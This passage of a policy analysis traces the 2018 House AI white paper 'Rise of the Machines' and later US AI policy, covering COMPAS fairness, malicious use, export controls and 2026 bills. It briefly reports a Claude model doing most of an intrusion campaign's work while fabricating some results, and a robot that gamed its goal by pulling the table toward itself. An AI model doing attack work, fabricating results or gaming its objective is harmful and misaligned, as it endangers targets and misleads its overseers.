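Differential privacy suits statistics and some kinds of machine learning, and the Census Bureau used it to protect the 2020 census. It would not have helped Equifax, because a lender needs one person's exact record. Buchanan also said that some companies might not adopt such protections because seeing the data is part of their business model.

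### Bias and the COMPAS scores

For decisions about people, Hurd and Kelly come closer to proposing a rule. Federal, state and local agencies that use AI for "consequential decisions" should ensure that the algorithms are "accountable and inspectable". They define neither word, but they take the second from Isbell, who had made three demands in his testimony to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology:

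- People should be able to inspect the algorithm.
- They should be able to find out what kind of data its makers trained it on. It is useful to know, Isbell said, that a medical system learned to detect heart attacks mostly from men.
- The system should be able to explain its decisions, so that an applicant learns why it gave a high risk score.

Etzioni thought it would be a mistake to require transparency by law. He asked the subcommittee to imagine choosing between two diagnostic systems for a child, a transparent one that is 80 percent accurate and a more opaque one that is 99 percent accurate. Almost anyone would choose the second, which makes 1 mistake in 100 instead of 20.

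But the example assumes that someone has already checked the 99 percent figure, including for patients like your child, and that takes a good deal of inspection. A patient and a doctor also both want a correct diagnosis, whereas a defendant facing a longer sentence may want to challenge the decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for the score. Buchanan drew this distinction in April, when he said that he could accept an unexplained cancer diagnosis if the system was very good, but that sentencing people with closed, proprietary systems should cause "extreme concern".

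The white paper's example is COMPAS, a system made by the company Northpointe that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Some American judges see its scores. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years.

| ProPublica's figures | Black defendants | White defendants |
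|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated lower risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case for bias on the first two rows. COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and it more often wrongly rated white defendants as lower risk.

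Kelly quoted this finding correctly in February. The white paper cuts the quotation short and adds that the black defendants with high ratings did not go on to commit another crime, although most of them did, as the third row shows.

Northpointe replied that the third row was the one that mattered. It argued that a higher-risk rating meant much the same thing for both groups, so a judge who relied on it would treat neither unfairly.

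Both sides' figures were correct. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that the two kinds of fairness conflict. If one group reoffends more often than another, an imperfect score cannot mean the same thing in both groups and also have the same error rates in both.

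For example, suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 40 of 100 in another. In each group, a score flags 60 percent of the people who reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 30 people correctly and 20 wrongly, so it flags 40 percent of the 50 who don't reoffend. In the second it flags 24 correctly and 16 wrongly, so it flags 27 percent of the 60 who don't reoffend. The gap appears even though the score works equally well in both groups by Northpointe's standard.

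By ProPublica's count, 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants in Broward County reoffended. That count is based on arrests and charges, not on all crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference, and Northpointe's defence is weaker than it looks.

Isbell's demands would not have settled this dispute. ProPublica found the unequal error rates from scores and court records, without seeing the algorithm, and a judge could not learn from the code which kind of fairness to prefer. As Buchanan told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology, much of the work of detecting bias is defining it first. Clark more practically suggested testing a system on the people least represented in the population it will serve. That requires data on outcomes, which an "inspectable" standard should cover but might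 not.

Etzioni's dilemma doesn't fit COMPAS well either. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, and that a simple formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions did about as well. For this task, at least, the court gave up transparency without gaining accuracy.

Federal rules now specify some of what "accountable" means. The White House budget office issued the current version in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who run it, keep a human responsible and give people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not meet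 these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

These requirements are much more specific than the white paper's. They contain less on Isbell's third demand, an explanation for each decision, and no longer include an earlier duty to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. They also apply only to federal agencies, so they don't cover the white paper's example, COMPAS, which is used by state and local justice systems.

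Inspection is easier to arrange before an agency buys a system than afterwards, when the seller can object by citing trade secrets. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support testing of AI during procurement.

### Malicious use and safety

Much of the white paper's account of malicious use comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, including researchers at Clark's organisation, OpenAI. The report sorts the threats into digital, physical and political ones. Brundage and his colleagues expected AI to make attacks cheaper and easier to carry out on a large scale, better targeted and harder to trace.

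On digital threats, Hurd and Kelly cite a survey in which 62 percent of information security experts expected attackers to use AI within a year. The survey is weak evidence because Cylance, which sold AI-based security software, conducted it among people at a security conference. Hurd and Kelly also say that the United States has begun to see cyberattacks that use AI, but their source is a 2017 newspaper item about an attack that another security company detected at a client in India.

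In the physical example, researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign and made an image recognition system misread it. The weakness was real, but the researchers had trained the system themselves and did not fool a car on the road. This is also an attack on AI, whereas most of the other examples are attacks that use AI, and the two kinds need different defences.

The political threat was disinformation, including deepfakes (realistic videos of people saying things they never said) and messages aimed at the people most likely to believe them.

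"Rise of the Machines" recommends that the government consider how people could use AI to do harm and "prepare for how to mitigate these harms". The recommendation names no agency, measure or deadline. The report it relies on was more specific, recommending that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that researchers consider misuse when they set their priorities.

The forecast about digital attacks has held up well. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although the AI also fabricated some results. In February 2026 Amazon's security staff reported that an attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries.

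It is less clear whether attacks have become harder to trace, as predicted. Anthropic could identify the group partly because the group was using Anthropic's service. A company cannot see how an attacker uses a downloaded model.

The approach of applying existing law first has had a success against political threats. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on "artificial" voices in automated calls already covered AI-generated voices. But existing federal law did not deal adequately with sexual deepfakes, and in 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish them without the consent of the person depicted.

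The witnesses had warned about AI safety as well as misuse. In April Buchanan told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that safety was "a more general concern", that the risk was "still quite severe" and that researchers had "barely scratched the surface". He wanted the United States to lead in this research. Lyons said that researchers must make sure AI systems stay consistent with human values, and her organisation had set up a working group on safety-critical AI. Clark wanted work on safety to advance at the same pace as work on capabilities.

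Clark also gave the clearest example. OpenAI had trained a robot to reach for a water bottle on a table, expecting it to pick the bottle up, but the robot learned to pull the table towards itself. It met the goal its makers had set, but not in the way they wanted, and nobody had attacked it or meant any harm. Clark was answering a question about predicting crime, where a system might be doing something equally odd and no one could easily find out.

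Hurd and Kelly kept only the call for standards to measure safety and security. A good standard might catch a robot that doesn't do what its makers want before anyone relied on it. But learning how to build one that does takes research, and they never mention safety in their long request for research money.

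## How the paper was received and what followed in US AI policy

Axios got the white paper first and, on the morning of its release, presented it as an alarm over China but called it "thin on specifics". The same day, HSToday's *Congressional Paper Tackles Artificial Intelligence Privacy, Bias, Security Concerns* and a MeriTalk summary credited it with "concrete recommendations". The phrase probably came from the committee's press release, which HSToday followed almost word for word. Axios's description was more accurate, since the recommendation on malicious use, for example, was to think about the harms and prepare for them.

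The outlets also summarized the paper's recommendations differently. MeriTalk focused on the four problem areas and mentioned research money, Hurd and Kelly's chief request, only in a closing quotation. Axios also listed four recommendations, but they were ways to promote AI: research money, open data, standards and prize competitions. Both lists are fair to the text, which covers the problems in one part and most of the proposals for promoting AI in another.

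Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, was even less accurate, reporting that the House was calling for more funding "to assert tighter controls, regulations, and education". Hurd and Kelly wanted the money for research and training. They told regulators to start with existing law, and they wanted an agreed way of measuring safety before any new rules.

Kelly may be part of the explanation. According to the magazine, she said the report advocated a single set of regulations for the whole government. In the words it quotes, she made the milder claim that rules on AI would need "a whole-of-government approach". But even that claim assumes there will be rules, which the white paper doesn't.

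The magazine also asked James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, who called the report "pretty good". He wanted investment in AI along with attention to safety, bias and ethics, and he pointed out that agencies already had authority over much of it, as the Department of Transportation did over self-driving cars. His comment is closer to what Hurd and Kelly wrote than the article's opening is, but it is brief and does little to test the paper's arguments.

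Other readers also expected more government action than the paper asks for. Hurd and Kelly had treated new rules as the last resort, but HPCwire, which covers supercomputing, found the paper "full of worry" and thought it was a step toward broader oversight. The law firm Akin Gump (2018) told its clients that the government should assess the risks "to develop the appropriate regulatory framework".

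On a press call that day, which Federal Times reported, Hurd went further than the white paper and said the country needed a national AI strategy, like the ones for quantum computing and nanotechnology. "Rise of the Machines" calls for leadership and for the Trump administration to build on the Obama reports, but not for a national strategy, which became the main aim of Hurd and Kelly's later work. Hurd also said it was still an open question whether, and how, the public would get to see what made an algorithm "inspectable", which leaves a large gap in the paper's recommendation about accountability.

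### Claims to be first

Kelly told Communications of the ACM that the subcommittee had written "Congress' first report on AI". It may have been the first by members of Congress, but the Government Accountability Office, which does investigations for Congress, had already published one in March 2018. Hurd and Kelly cite it in their first footnote.

In a one-minute speech on the House floor, Kelly (2020), in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, said that she and Hurd had held "the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence" in early 2018. This is wrong, since the white paper lists Senate hearings from 2016 and 2017. Senator Ted Cruz chaired the 2016 hearing and made the same claim when he opened it, according to the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The call for US leadership wasn't new in 2018 either. Route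 Fifty (2016) reported that Cruz had pointed to Chinese investment and said it was vital for the United States to "remain a global leader".

Hurd and Kelly counted six congressional hearings on AI up to September 2018: their own three, two in the Senate and one held by the House Science Committee that June. They missed at least one. In November 2017, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on how companies' algorithms affect consumers (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Algorithms*, 2018). One witness introduced himself as a leading researcher in machine learning (Kearns, *Testimony of Michael Kearns*, 2017). Hurd and Kelly counted a Senate hearing that year on "Digital Decision-Making", so it is hard to see why they left this one out.

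Hearings about robots are harder to classify. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Disrupter Series* (2016) covers one on advanced robotics, and Congress's Joint Economic Committee held another on robots and automation in May 2016. In *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation*, Keiper (2016), a witness at the second hearing, reminded members that one of the committee's subcommittees had spent two weeks on automation in October 1955. The white paper dates the term "artificial intelligence" to 1956.

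None of this weakens Hurd and Kelly's argument much. They cited the number of hearings to show that Congress had paid AI too little attention, and seven or eight would have shown this about as well as six.

### The executive order and the 2020 papers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on AI in February 2019, less than five months after the white paper came out. The order directed agencies to give AI priority in their research spending, open more data to researchers, train workers and help develop technical standards, all of which Hurd and Kelly had asked for.

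The order doesn't cite the paper's proposals, however, and there is little reason to think they caused it. The White House had been working on AI since at least its summit in May 2018. The Obama administration's reports and several of the subcommittee's witnesses had also made similar proposals, so the Trump administration could have found them elsewhere.

At an event in October 2019, Lynne Parker, a White House official, described the order as setting out the administration's AI strategy, according to SIFMA's *Bipartisan Policy Center Event on the Future of AI* (2019). Hurd evidently thought the country still needed a national strategy. That month he announced a project with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, "aimed at establishing a national strategy", according to the center's *BPC Announces New AI Initiative*.

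The project produced four papers in 2020, on the workforce, national security, research and ethics. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worked on the national security paper, and the Center for a New American Security, Scharre's think tank, worked on the research paper. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, *AI and the Workforce* and *AI and Ethics* all describe the effort as a way to further Hurd and Kelly's work in "Rise of the Machines". But Hurd and Kelly advised on all of these papers, so the citations show that they continued their own project and don't show that they had persuaded anyone else.

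The new papers addressed the complaint about a lack of specifics. The national security paper alone makes 25 recommendations, most of which name the agency that should act.

The Bipartisan Policy Center also consulted a wider range of people than the subcommittee had heard from in 2018. Its *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* lists staff from the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, but nobody from a trade union, although one of the papers was about the workforce.

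The same page lists nine companies thanked for "generous financial support": Amazon, Bank of America, Cotiviti, IEM, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Palantir, Prudential and Workday. Some had an obvious interest in the advice. Amazon and Palantir sell computing and software to the US military, and the national security paper urges the Defense Department to use AI more widely in logistics. But it also tells defence and intelligence agencies to keep machine learning out of safety-critical work until the technology is far more reliable, which a seller wouldn't normally ask for.

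The ethics paper kept the white paper's rule of starting with existing law, and recommended that regulators treat uses differently according to their risk and that standards stay voluntary. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose letter Hurd and Kelly had quoted in 2018, nevertheless read it as a plan for Congress to regulate AI. The title of EPIC's *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020) was more accurate about privacy, because the ethics paper supported a federal privacy law. The white paper had only recommended that agencies review existing laws.

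### House Resolution 1250

Hurd and Kelly then turned the four papers into a resolution, which the House adopted unanimously on 8 December 2020. MeriTalk counted 78 actions in it, none of them binding, because a resolution of this kind only states the opinion of one chamber and never goes to the Senate or the president. Shapiro had suggested something like it at the April 2018 hearing, where he said Congress could at least express its sense of a national goal when legislation was too hard to pass.

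*H. Res. 1250*, a 2020 U.S. House resolution, cites the white paper in its findings and quotes the paper's conclusion that America's lead depends on "political leadership from Congress and the Executive Branch". This is the paper's most official citation, although Hurd and Kelly introduced the resolution themselves.

The resolution also begins with existing law, asking congressional committees to find out which laws apply to AI, look for gaps and consider how to fill them. It calls standards and measurement essential but drops the white paper's condition that an agreed standard must come before any new regulation.

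The resolution includes several things that Hurd and Kelly left out of the 2018 white paper. It cites China's 2017 national plan. It says that the United States must attract the best researchers from around the world and that a diverse workforce helps to reduce bias, two of the points Kelly had made at the hearings. It also recommends diplomacy, including talks with China and Russia about AI safety and a way to communicate in a crisis.

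On the same day, the House voted 335 to 78 for the annual defence bill, which contained the National AI Initiative Act. According to CSET (2020), the act would create an AI office in the White House, a committee to coordinate agencies, a panel of outside advisers and a task force to plan shared computing for researchers. The National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and NIST could also receive billions of dollars for AI research if later budgets provided the money. Trump vetoed the defence bill, but Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

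This law did much more than the resolution and gave Hurd and Kelly a good deal of what they wanted. But it came from Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the leaders of the House Science Committee, who had introduced it as a separate bill in March 2020. The resolution passed on the same day as the law, so it can't have shaped the law. The white paper may have helped make such laws seem normal to both parties, though that is hard to show.

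### Export controls

Hurd and Kelly's position changed most on export controls, the limits on what companies may sell abroad. At a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Information Technology in April 2018, Issa asked whether the Commerce Department needed specific authority to control exports of AI, as the government had done with satellites and nuclear technology. Clark answered that such controls "do not really apply here". He said AI ran on consumer hardware and rested on mathematics that 17-year-olds learn in every country. Issa was not convinced. He mentioned North Korea's weapons and said he might have "a different view on the export controls".

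Hurd and Kelly didn't discuss export controls in the white paper or mention the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump had signed six weeks earlier. The act required the Commerce Department to develop controls for emerging technologies.

By 2020 their partners had found a way around Clark's objection, which was to control the chips and leave the software alone. The argument in the national security paper runs like this:

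1. Developing the most advanced AI takes so much computation that it is practical only on the latest specialised chips. For AI work, such a chip can be more than 10,000 times faster and more efficient than an older general-purpose one.
2. Only a few companies can make these chips, and they are in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.
3. China is trying to build its own chip factories, but it has to import the equipment. Most of the specialised equipment comes from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.
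4. So a handful of friendly governments, acting together, could limit China's access to advanced AI.

Clark's answer was reasonable for the AI of early 2018, much of which ran on ordinary hardware. It applied less well to systems that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Both views can be right, since a government can block shipments of machinery much more easily than it can keep ideas from spreading.

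The paper recommended that South Korea and Taiwan match existing American controls on chips, which covered military uses and military buyers in China and Russia. For chipmaking equipment, it recommended that governments refuse export licences by default. The rules already covered machines that print circuits at 45 nanometres or finer (a smaller number means a more advanced chip), but governments had approved most licence applications, and China had reached 14 nanometres. Strict enforcement would have kept China's own factories at 65 nanometres, and AI on those chips would cost 25 times more than on the best ones.

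Hurd and Kelly's partners expected chip production to move to other countries, where friendly governments could check who was buying. Factories there would still sell to Chinese customers, so the partners were not proposing to cut China off completely. Press accounts left this out. A summary on CSET's website of a Wired article says that Hurd and Kelly wanted to "cut off China's access to AI-specific silicon chips", and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Report Calls for Prioritizing National Security in AI Development* refers to "strict export controls", although the paper called for controls that were "carefully targeted and strictly enforced".

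The resolution that December was weaker. Its findings say that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment "will be important policy tools", but under that heading it recommends only that the United States work with allies to prevent China and Russia from misusing AI.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department went further than the 2020 paper's proposals on chips, restricting sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers in general, not only military ones. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules on chipmaking equipment in 2023. The policy closely followed the 2020 paper's reasoning, but many analysts, at CSET and elsewhere, had been making the same case, and none of the policy came from the 2018 white paper.

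### The 2024 task force and the 2026 bills

In December 2024 a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, published a far longer report on AI, with 66 findings and more than 80 recommendations. Much of it resembled "Rise of the Machines". The task force wanted federal money for research, a central role for NIST in standards, and more training. It also advised Congress to ask whether AI had created a new problem or only changed an old one that existing law covered, and it preferred to leave regulation to the agencies that already oversaw each industry.

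The new issues came mostly from generative AI, which produces text, images and software. The task force discussed copyright, freely downloadable models and data centres' electricity use. It also considered whether federal law should override state laws on AI, a question that hardly arose in 2018, when few states had such laws.

The bills before Congress in late 2026 are a bigger departure. That December, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them, none of which is law, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act,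 would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

These proposals don't fit the white paper's three questions well. The questions work best for narrow systems, while the bills' sponsors want general-purpose models examined before anyone uses them. The sponsors also wouldn't wait for a widely agreed measure of safety, which was Hurd and Kelly's minimum condition for new rules. The regulator would have to start testing with existing, imperfect methods.

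Congress's interest in liability has also changed direction. In 2018 Issa wanted to know how Congress could protect companies that followed best practices, whereas the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models do something unintended that affects other people. Clark's table-pulling robot was an early, harmless example of such unintended behavior.
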